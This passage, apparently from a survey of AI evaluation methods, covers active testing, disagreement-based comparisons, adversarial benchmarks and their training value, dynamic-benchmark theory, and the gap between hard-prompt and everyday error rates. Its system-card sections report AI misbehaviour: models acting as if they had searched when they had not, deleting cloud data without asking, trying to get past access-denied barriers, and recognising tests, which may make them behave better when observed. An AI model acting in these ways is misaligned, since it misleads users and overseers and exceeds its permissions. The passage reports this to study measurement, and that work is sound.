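The original method works best if the surrogate is retrained as new labels arrive, but this takes too much computation with large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) simplified the method by showing the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification tasks, the error of the performance estimates was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

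The clearest failure came on SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences, where the large surrogate did poorly at testing the large model. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. The tested model had given the reference label a probability below about 0.7% on 45 sentences, and they found that 75% of those labels were wrong. Removing such sentences reduced the problem, and a stricter cut-off eliminated it.

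The weights explain why a few wrong labels can distort the results so much. If the surrogate and the tested model both confidently give the right answer, the expected loss is tiny and the sentence is unlikely to be selected. If it is selected, it gets a large weight. If its label is wrong, the correct answer counts as a large loss, which the weight increases further.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem when models write out their answers instead of choosing a label. Two versions of the weighted method failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate often gave confident predictions on questions where the tested model was uncertain, and the resulting large weights made the estimates unstable.

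One alternative method has a small model answer each question ten times. The method then sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning, and samples more heavily from groups where the small model is inconsistent. The final estimate averages the results within each group and weights each group by its size.

Liu and colleagues used settings that keep each group's sampling rate to at most 1.67 times that of any other, before rounding. In the film-review example, the risky reviews had nine times the rate of the safe ones. The narrower range keeps any single result from dominating but limits the possible gain. Tests with models including the GPT-5.4 series needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling for the same precision. This reduction is smaller than the one Kossen and colleagues reported for images, but it is probably a better guide to what testers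 can expect with current language models.

### Asking people only where models disagree

A simpler way to compare two models without wasting labels is to label only the examples on which they disagree. If two image classifiers give the same answer for an image, they are either both right or both wrong, so labeling that image can't show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the images in a pool, and one is right on 50% of those while the other is right on 30%. The first classifier's accuracy on the whole pool must then be two percentage points higher, however accurate they both are on the other 90%.

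In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this idea in a method called the maximum discrepancy competition. They downloaded 168,000 unlabelled photographs and ran eleven classifiers on all of them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they picked the 30 photographs on which the two answers differed most. The difference between "chihuahua" and "watermelon", for example, counts as larger than the difference between "chihuahua" and another breed of dog. Both classifiers had to be at least 80% confident, and a limit on repeated answers kept the photographs varied.

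Five graduate students labelled the resulting 1,650 photographs, about 1% of the pool. For each photograph, they only had to say whether it contained what each of the two classifiers had named, rather than choose from hundreds of classes. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs. Both were right on 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed two objects, and both were wrong on 13.6%.

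The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. It also separated some classifiers with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. VGG16BN and ResNet34 scored 73.36% and 73.31% on ImageNet, but VGG16BN finished two places higher in the competition. It also finished ahead of ResNet101, which scored 77.37% on ImageNet.

This doesn't prove that VGG16BN is the better classifier for ordinary photographs. The method selects the largest and most confident disagreements, so the winner may only be better at avoiding extreme mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the competition can't measure absolute performance and recommend using it alongside accuracy. A random sample of the disagreements would let them estimate the accuracy gap, as in the example above, but it would contain fewer of the striking failures they wanted to study.

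Both classifiers in a pair have the same influence on which photographs the students label, so neither is disadvantaged the way a model is when it alone filters a test. However, the method misses any mistake that the two share. Wang and colleagues found that VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A. A competition between the two would select none of these photographs, which make up 42% of the test.

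*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to eight chatbots, including GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro. A program selected the instructions on which two chatbots' replies differed most, avoiding any that resembled those it had already chosen. People then picked the better reply or declared a tie, and the researchers combined the results using the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players.

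The method is less efficient for writing than for classification, because two replies can be completely different and equally good. If two chatbots write excellent poems on the same subject, the replies may look like a strong disagreement, but Feng and colleagues recognise that such ties contribute little to the ranking. More recently, *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applied the idea to reward models, which score other models' answers.

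### Old answers and new models

Adaptive testing depends on parameters estimated from past models, and these may not hold for new ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no past model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, because there is no evidence of how hard each one is. A model that is better than all its predecessors will quickly reach these questions, and the method then has no sound basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the parameters with results from newer models.

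A question's usefulness also changes as models improve. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) analysed 29 datasets with 18 language models and found that HellaSwag was one of the three best at distinguishing the strongest models of the time, while SNLI was already saturated. Four years later, Hofmann and colleagues tested OLMo2-7B on 500 random HellaSwag questions and found no consistent rise in accuracy during the last 30% of its training. When they chose the questions adaptively, the model's estimated ability kept rising. HellaSwag therefore still contained some useful questions for a model at that level, but far fewer than before.

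To update the parameters, researchers need each model's result on each question, but Rodriguez and colleagues note that often only a benchmark's organisers have these results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, aims to make them more widely available. Its creators used the data to compare GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Wordle Arena, a word-game test. The Wordle items were generally harder and their difficulty varied more. The creators concluded that GPQA might quickly go from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena would probably keep providing difficult items.

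A single ability scale can also hide a model's weaknesses. Hofmann and colleagues first used one scale for all six of their benchmarks. One of these, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model called Amber-6.7B got worse at it during training, but its estimated ability on the shared scale went up. The fitted model concealed the decline by giving more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. Using a separate scale for each benchmark fixed this, but even within one benchmark, two models can have the same ability score and different weaknesses.

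Such differences are common between model families. Li describes a study that compared descendants of Llama and Qwen that had the same total scores. On five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions strongly favoured one family over the other. The researchers then used two features to predict which family new questions would favour, and sorted them accordingly. On two benchmarks where the families had been almost tied, either family could lead by six to eleven points, depending on which group of questions the researchers used.

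Anyone who chooses questions by how much information they give on a single scale could therefore favour one family of models without noticing. One response is to keep the questions that work most similarly across families. Zheng and Yang did this, using half the developers' models to choose questions for the other half. The overall ranking stayed much the same, but nearly tied models from different families changed places more often than with comparable random selections.

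## What the failures reveal, and whether training on them helps

Builders of adversarial benchmarks hoped to learn what models get wrong, as well as which model is better. Some researchers sorted the examples that models failed by the kind of reasoning they require. Others trained models on these examples, because if the examples reflect a general weakness, the models should also improve on material that nobody wrote to fool them.

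### Tagging 3,200 failures by hand

The validation set of Adversarial NLI consists of 3,200 examples that fooled a model. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, a linguist spent several hundred hours tagging them with the kinds of reasoning a person needs to label them correctly. There are 40 tags, and an example can have several. In one example, the passage describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as one of the first people to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, and the statement paired with it calls him the only one. The linguist tagged this example for its use of "first" and for what "one of the first" implies about other people.

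| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or judgements from outside the passage | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic logic and word meaning, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Implied meaning, wordplay and rearranged sentences | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Who or what a word refers to, including names and family ties | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

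The large drop in examples about numbers in round 3 probably comes from the new kinds of passage. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of that round's examples based on Wikipedia, about the same share as in the first two rounds, but in only 17.2% of those based on news and 3.5% of those based on fiction. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and writers kept using them. For the small drop in round 2, the paper suggests that retraining may have taught the models to handle numbers better.

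The paper measured how hard each kind of example was by the average probability that each model gave to the right label. The RoBERTa model from round 3 averaged 0.52 on numbers, about 0.45 on most other kinds and 0.41 on reference. The paper calls reference the hardest category for all models, but the BERT model from round 1 did worst on the tricky examples (0.21) and on numbers (0.22). Among examples that needed outside knowledge, RoBERTa did fairly well when it had to know that New York City is on the East Coast, worse on facts such as the current year, and worst on matters of opinion. Few examples in any round depended on what a name suggests, such as that Fido is probably a dog.

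These tags are more useful for describing the test than for explaining why models failed it, because the linguist tagged only examples that had fooled a model. The percentages therefore have no baseline. If 40% of the statements that the models judged correctly also involved numbers, then numbers did not make the others hard.

The finer tags are also less reliable than they seem. A second linguist tagged 200 of the examples and agreed with the first on 92% of the broad-tag decisions and 75% of the finer-tag ones. The paper treats 50% as chance, but chance agreement is higher for rare tags. For example, two people who each apply a tag to a random 10% of examples will agree 82% of the time.

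### Photographs that fooled six classifiers

In early 2021, Google researchers ran CATS4ML, a contest that extended the idea of *Beat the Machine* to photographs. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes the contest's aim as finding "unknown unknowns". Participants searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs with machine-made labels, for images that might have been wrongly given one of 23 labels, such as "bird", "muffin" or "nurse".

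In *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), ten people submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs, and between 19 and 33 raters judged each one. On 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" received two thirds of the votes. Many of these images lacked the information needed to decide. For example, a photograph of someone in a white coat may not show whether the person is a physician.

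Parrish and colleagues ran six Google classifiers on the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer. All six were right on 27% of the pairs. At least one was wrong on the other 73%, so the participants, who knew the machine-made labels, were fairly good at spotting likely mistakes. All six were wrong on 710 pairs (11%), but they were variants of the same design, so those pairs may not be hard for other kinds of classifier.

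The raters also picked likely reasons for each mistake. They blamed a similar-looking object for 55% of the pairs that all six classifiers got wrong, but for only 15% of those that two got wrong. They blamed an unusual depiction for 33% and 59%, respectively. This suggests that lookalikes were the harder problem for the classifiers. But these reasons are the raters' guesses. Nobody tested, for example, whether a classifier that seemed to rely on the background would give a different answer if the background changed.

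The raters' judgements also depended on how the researchers asked for them. One group said whether the label fitted the image, and another saw the model's answer and said whether it was correct. The two groups' verdicts differed for 35.8% of the image-label pairs that both judged, nearly always because one verdict was clear and the other was unclear. For one image, 68% of the first group said that it showed lipstick, but 71% of the second group agreed with the model that it did not. Benchmark builders who show checkers a model's answer may therefore discard some real errors.

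### Hard for models but not for people

A question that nobody can answer reveals no weakness specific to models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore that counts a question as adversarial only if people do better on it than models. They used item response theory to put people and models on the same ability scale, and scored each question as follows:

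AdvScore = (h − m) ÷ (1 + s) × (1 + k)

Here h is the chance that a typical above-average person answers correctly, and m is the same chance for a typical above-average model. The term s measures how much the most able people differ in their chance of answering correctly, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. The term k equals 1 − exp(−a), where a is the question's discrimination, so questions that better separate strong from weak respondents score higher.

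Suppose people have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, models have a 60% chance, s is 0.05 and k is 0.9. The score is 0.20 ÷ 1.05 × 1.9, or 0.36. If better models reach 85%, the score for the same question falls to −0.09.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets. They built one of them, AdvQA, from trivia questions that people wrote while seeing the answers of several small models. TrickMe is an older dataset of the same kind. FM2 contains true and false claims from an online game, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer.

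| | AdvScore | Gap between people and models | Disagreement among able people (s) | Discrimination (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

TrickMe was the most adversarial set for 2020 models, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so by this measure they have become easier for models than for people.

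The comparison depends heavily on who supplied the human answers. Teams of trivia experts supplied some of them for AdvQA, while crowd workers supplied all of them for Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. Part of Bamboogle's negative score therefore reflects what crowd workers don't know. The fall in a single set's score over time is better evidence, because the human answers stayed the same while the models changed.

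### Which weaknesses lasted

The models Sung and colleagues tested, the newest of which came out in 2024, still had trouble with questions about everyday life and common sense. One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. GPT-4 identified the country but answered "Russia" instead of naming the president.

Some old weaknesses have largely disappeared from the best models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five leading models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, so a model couldn't rely on the usual letter order and had to apply the rule to unfamiliar material. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the puzzles at one level and 97.3% at the other, but its results varied with that setting.

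On Adversarial NLI, GPT-3 scored not much above chance in 2020. Researchers still use the benchmark; for example, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) includes its third round in a study of how to choose examples for a prompt. But a high score today could partly reflect training on examples that have been public for years, and some of the labels are no longer correct. One passage is about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The statement that it is "both 41 years old and 15 years old" was correct when it was written in 2019. A model that calculates the ages in 2026 gets 48 and 22, and is marked wrong if it rejects the statement.

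Models failed the trick examples in Adversarial NLI when they missed implied meanings and wordplay, but newer models can also make the opposite mistake and see tricks where there are none. In *The Riddle Riddle*, which tested models without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.8% of the problems that had a trick but only 30.1% of those that merely looked as if they had one. It still used inventive reasoning in 78% of its answers to the problems without a trick. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on the problems with a trick and 46.6% on those without, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.3% and 61.6%. A benchmark made only of trick questions would have ranked Opus first and missed that it did worst of the three on the other problems.

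### One round of training on 10,000 passages

If examples that fool a model expose general weaknesses, they should also make good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Workers in the first two groups earned a bonus of 15 cents each time they fooled the model. Each group wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages.

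The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set got those three. The second got three random questions from the same group, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third got three random questions from the workers who had no model. The table shows the share of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference after training on each set.

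| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from workers trying to fool BERT | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| AdversarialQA, written against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
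| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial data helped on AdversarialQA and DROP, whose questions also had to fool a model, but hurt on most ordinary tests. Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT, which scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside benchmarks when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones, often by more than ten percentage points.

Adding fooling questions to existing data could be worse than adding nothing. RoBERTa scored 38.6% on NewsQA after training on 23,100 older questions. Adding the fooling questions lowered the score to 33.9%, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 44.2%.

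The first two columns of results show that keeping only the successful attempts was a mistake. Models trained on random questions from the same workers did about as well on AdversarialQA and better on every other test in the table. The selection may have removed easy questions that a model needs to learn from. It may also have raised the share of wrong reference answers, since Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions.

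People also asked about different things when they were trying to fool a model. The adversarial validation set had 50 questions that began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set. Workers had probably learned to avoid dates because BERT handled them well. A model trained on the adversarial questions therefore had fewer examples of a common kind of question to learn from.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

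Kaushik and colleagues had collected only one round of questions written to fool fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few for the method to help. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, all from old books, and a simplified, two-label version of natural language inference. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

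Each group wrote 550 statements per round. After other workers checked the labels, each group had about 7,000 statements. The researchers set aside 50 statements from each round for validation and trained on the rest, whether or not those statements had fooled the model. For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten passages without using a model, and the team dropped 21 that people found unclear.

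Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then the benefit levelled off. By round 20, training on statements written against the changing model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones. Training on statements written against the fixed model gave a result between the two. People scored 93.2%, even though the models had trained on about 700 statements for each passage.

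Part of the gain was specific to RoBERTa, the model that the workers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on each of the three collections, it scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements and 85.8% after training on those written to fool RoBERTa as it changed. That is 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but may still have been better value, because more ordinary statements would probably have added little.

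The results are less contradictory than they look. After one round, adversarial data was the worse choice for ordinary tests in both studies. The later advantage that Wallace and colleagues found depends on three features of their design:

- **Retraining.** Once a model had learned to handle one trick, workers had to find another. Their statements became grammatically more complex over the rounds. Kaushik and colleagues' workers could keep using a trick that worked.
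- **Density.** Hundreds of statements about one passage can cover much of what there is to ask about it. Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had about three questions per passage.
- **The test.** The expert statements were about the passages used in training, and the experts had meant them to be challenging. Kaushik and colleagues tested on other benchmarks with other kinds of text.

The advantage disappeared when Wallace and colleagues tried two outside benchmarks, MultiNLI and HANS, the second of which tests whether models rely on overlapping words. Training on any of the three collections left the model's accuracy on both about where it had been before. Twenty rounds had taught the model a lot about ten passages, but apparently nothing that helped on these benchmarks. Twenty rounds on thousands of passages might teach more general skills, but that experiment would be far more expensive.

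### Why repeated rounds can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what repeated rounds can guarantee under ideal conditions. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model on the current data. Its error rate on that data is at most ε.
2. People find everything the model gets wrong on the full range of inputs and supply a fair sample of it.
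3. The data for the next round mixes the original data and the errors of each past model in equal parts.

At the end, all the models vote on each answer. Suppose there are a million film reviews and ε is 1%. Model 1 misjudges at most 10,000 reviews. Half of model 2's training data comes from the original reviews and half from model 1's errors. Since its error rate on the mixture is at most 1%, it is wrong on at most 2% of either half. It therefore misjudges at most 20,000 of the million reviews, and at most 200 of those that model 1 misjudged.

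Model 3's data has three equal parts, so the model can be wrong on at most 3% of each. It shares at most 300 errors with model 1 and 600 with model 2. The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 200 + 300 + 600 = 1,100 reviews, or 0.11%. In general, the vote's error rate after three rounds is at most 11ε².

More rounds may not help much, because every model can repeat the same rare mistake. For example, a model might misjudge 200 of 80,000 reviews, including one that says "not bad at all". If people supply all 200 for training, the next model could learn the other 199 but misjudge "not bad at all" again, along with 199 reviews that no earlier model got wrong. This can happen because that review is only 0.5% of the errors people supplied, and the model is allowed to be wrong on 1% of them.

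If this continues, every model will misjudge "not bad at all", so their vote will be wrong too. After 200 rounds, each old batch of errors is also such a small part of the training mixture that a new model can get a whole batch wrong, even though earlier models had learned it.

In this example the vote is wrong on one review in 80,000, or 0.00125%. In general, this error rate is ε²/8, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of rounds can guarantee a lower one. They conclude that there is no provable benefit after the third round. However, the error rate guaranteed after three rounds is 0.11%, almost 90 times the 0.00125% limit, so later rounds could still help in practice.

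In their simulations, the vote's error rate also levelled off, on average, and stayed above zero however long the process ran. They ran the process 100 times on a set of small images and 50 times on SNLI, using only examples that a model of the same design had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The models were tiny by current standards, so the result shows that stalling can happen outside a specially built example, but not how soon a large model would stall.

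Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 3% of the reviews have random labels. Any model will disagree with about half of these labels, or 1.5% of all reviews, while its real errors make up at most 1% of all reviews. Randomly labeled reviews then make up at least 60% of the examples people hand over and at least 31.5% of the data in the second round.

### Adding a second layer

Shirali and colleagues also analysed a hierarchical design with nine rounds. The organisers run three rounds and combine the resulting models by a vote. They add the combined model's errors to the data and run three more rounds in the same way. After a third group of rounds, a vote among the three combined models decides the final answer. This design changes the guaranteed limit on error from 11ε² to 543ε³.

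| Error rate of one model on its training data | Limit after three rounds | Limit after nine rounds in two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 54% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.000054% |

The second layer improves the guarantee only if a single model's error rate is below about 2%. If that rate is 10%, even the three-round limit exceeds it, so the limit guarantees nothing useful. These are upper limits, and actual results could be much better. But the theory guarantees little for models like those of Wallace and colleagues, which were wrong on about 16% of the expert test.

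The layered design needs three times as many rounds, and the organisers must run them in order because each group of rounds depends on the errors found in the one before. A third layer would take 27 rounds. Wallace and colleagues ran 20, the most in any real project that Shirali and colleagues knew of. Real projects also lack people who can find every error and sample fairly from them. Workers submit the errors they happen to think of, so rare mistakes are probably more likely to survive.

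### From a failure to its cause

A confirmed failure shows that a model makes a certain mistake, but the mistake usually has several possible explanations. The Adversarial NLI writer who fooled a model with the statement about the goose thought that the word "believed" had caused the mistake. The model might instead have failed to connect chanting a name with knowing it. To find out, a researcher could replace "believed" with "thought", changing nothing else, and make the same change in many other statements. If the model then got most of them right, the word probably caused the mistakes.

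Contrast sets apply this method to test items, and *The Riddle Riddle* does something similar by comparing problems with and without a trick. Kaushik and colleagues applied it to an entire data collection procedure. They randomly assigned which workers faced a model, so they could attribute the shortage of "when" questions to the attempt to fool BERT rather than to the workers' own habits.

Even when the cause of a model's failures is well established, a company can't tell from the benchmark how often its customers will see those failures. Numbers mattered in about 40% of the Adversarial NLI examples from Wikipedia and in 3.5% of those from fiction, so the figure depends on the passages that the researchers chose. To estimate the rate for its own system, a company needs a sample of what its customers write.

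## Why a score on hard examples does not give the everyday error rate

Some developers sample what their customers write and report the results next to those from a hard test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in April, gives two results for harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content. On deliberately challenging prompts, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses were unsafe. In a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use, an estimated 0.056% of conversation turns were unsafe. The first figure is about 320 times the second.

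### Two selections from real conversations

Both sets come from real conversations, so the difference is mainly in how OpenAI selected them. For the challenging set, it chose cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It introduced this set because its older safety tests were close to saturated. OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging set don't represent average use.

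The everyday estimate comes from a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
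4. Have a grading model check that response for each type of misbehaviour.
5. After release, grade the new model's real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

The 17.8% is a share of hand-picked hard cases, while the 0.056% is a share of all turns, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas that are very unlikely to lead to harassment. The risk over a conversation of several turns is higher than the risk per turn. If every turn carried the same independent risk, a 20-turn conversation would have a 1.1% chance of containing a harassing response. But the 0.056% estimate leaves out the other safeguards that OpenAI runs around the model, so users should see fewer such responses than it implies.

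OpenAI also cautions that its traffic changes over time and that the simulation can be significantly biased. For the previous model, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 36.5 harassing responses per 100,000 turns and later measured 63.4. If the GPT-5.5 estimate is too low by the same factor, the true rate is about 0.1%, and the rate on challenging prompts is still about 180 times as high.

The challenging set also has measurement problems. In the "hate" category, the share of responses graded unsafe rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the increase came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the model lost points for acceptable answers, as happens when an answer key is wrong.

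### No fixed conversion factor

Hard cases do not always exaggerate the everyday error rate by the same factor, so dividing by 320 does not reliably give a usable estimate. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 show how the factor varies. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Category | Unsafe on challenging prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
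|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Help with self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio for graphic violence is twenty times that for sexual content. A safety team that set its priorities by the challenging prompts would work on graphic violence first, although sexual content was eight times as common in real use. A score of zero doesn't rule out failures in real use either. GPT-5.4 scored zero for non-violent wrongdoing but still helped with it about 11 times in 100,000 turns.

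Williams and colleagues also tried a more careful conversion. For each category, they fitted a curve to the results of three earlier models and used it to turn GPT-5.4's score on the challenging prompts into an everyday rate:

log(everyday rate) = α × log(unsafe share on challenging prompts) + β

This worked fairly well for harassment, where it gave 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the true rate of 63.4 than the simulation's forecast was. For non-violent wrongdoing it gave 0.7, when the true rate was 11.4. A curve with two adjustable numbers, fitted to only three data points, can easily be wrong, especially when the new score lies outside the range of the old ones.

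A score on hard examples may also fail to show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Across three model updates and nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The challenging prompts gave the correct direction of change in 7 of these cases, and the simulation in 12. Three of the six misses were for extremist content, where every model scored 100% on the challenging prompts while the real rate rose and fell. Excluding those ties, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases, but 10 cases are too few to distinguish this result from chance.

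In another of the misses, help with violent wrongdoing fell in real use from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but rose on the challenging prompts from 2.1% to 2.9%. The fall is probably real, since it is about 2.3 standard errors if each sampled conversation counts once, but the rise could be chance. Someone who had only the results on the challenging prompts would have expected more of this behaviour after the release.

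The simulation also predicted exact rates poorly. It did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The simulation did better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

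Hard tests can also differ from ordinary use because models recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the cases in every conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The conventional tests included exam questions, coding tasks and situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a very hard test can make it look safer than it is.

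### What the next system card left out

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026 for OpenAI's later flagship, still reports error rates on challenging prompts and repeats the warning that they are not representative. But its section on disallowed content gives no matching estimate from ordinary conversations, so readers can't make the same comparison for this model.

The card instead includes a simulation of coding work by OpenAI's employees. The company replayed 54,218 tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 0.063% of the tasks for Astra and 0.135% for Sol. In a separate test where every task runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied message, Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%.

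Both results favour Astra, but they cover different behaviours, so neither can substitute for the other. Employees' coding tasks are also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT users receive harassing replies. The replay wasn't entirely natural either, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

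### Shares and error rates

The gap between the two kinds of score follows from simple arithmetic. If every input belongs to exactly one type, then

overall error rate = sum over all types of (share of inputs of that type × error rate on that type)

The film-review classifier that is wrong on 1% of reviews might have these results:

| Type of review | Share of all reviews | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
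|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| A negation decides the verdict | 4% | 12% | 0.48% |
| Ironic | 1% | 33% | 0.33% |
| All reviews | 100% | | 1.00% |

A hard set made of equal numbers of negated and ironic reviews would give an error rate of 22.5%. If the same classifier is used on a website where 10% of reviews are ironic, 4% depend on a negation and 86% are plain, its overall error rate rises to almost 4%, but its score on the hard set doesn't change. The overall rate depends on how common each kind of review is on the website, and a set of hard examples doesn't include that information.

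At best, a hard set gives the error rate for each type of review, and only if its negated reviews are a fair sample of all negated reviews. If a builder keeps only the negated reviews that the classifier got wrong, the classifier's error rate on them is 100%, not 12%.

The same arithmetic puts a rough limit on how common OpenAI's hard cases can be. If x is the share of turns that are as risky as the challenging prompts, harassing responses to those turns make up x × 17.8% of all responses. That can't exceed the overall rate of 0.056%, so x is at most about 0.3%, or one turn in 320. This limit assumes the simulation is accurate and the two graders apply the same standard.

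### When the better model on hard items is worse overall

Two models can also change places. Li gives a formula for a benchmark that keeps some questions from a larger pool and leaves out a share W:

true gap = (1 − W) × gap on kept items + W × gap on excluded items

Suppose a filter keeps the hardest 2% of a pool, so W is 98%.

| | Kept items (2%) | Excluded items (98%) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
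| Model A | 60.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Model B | 50.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| A's lead, in points | +10.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Model A scores ten points higher than model B on the hard benchmark. In the whole pool, however, A makes about 19 mistakes per 1,000 items and B makes 15, so most users would be better off with B.

To erase A's overall lead, B must be ahead on the excluded items by A's lead on the kept items times (1 − W) ÷ W, where W is the share of the pool that was excluded. Here that is only 0.2 points. If the filter had kept half the pool, B would need to be ten points ahead on the other half, which is impossible if A gets 98.9% of it right. The risk of a reversal therefore depends heavily on how much of the pool the builders excluded. The filter for KMMMU, the test made from Korean exams, kept about 5% of the questions, so a deficit of 0.26 points on the other 95% would erase a five-point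 lead.

Few benchmark builders score models on what they excluded, so it is hard to say how often hard sets mislead in practice. Li tested this for WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict links between word meanings. Its builders had left out 63% of the relevant meanings in WordNet, a large database of English words. When Li restored these as possible answers, one of 15 pairs of models swapped order in the ranking. The swap disappeared when Li gave more weight to excluded meanings that had as many known links as the kept ones. This result is weak evidence of how often hard sets mislead, because WN18RR's builders did not choose its contents by what models got wrong.

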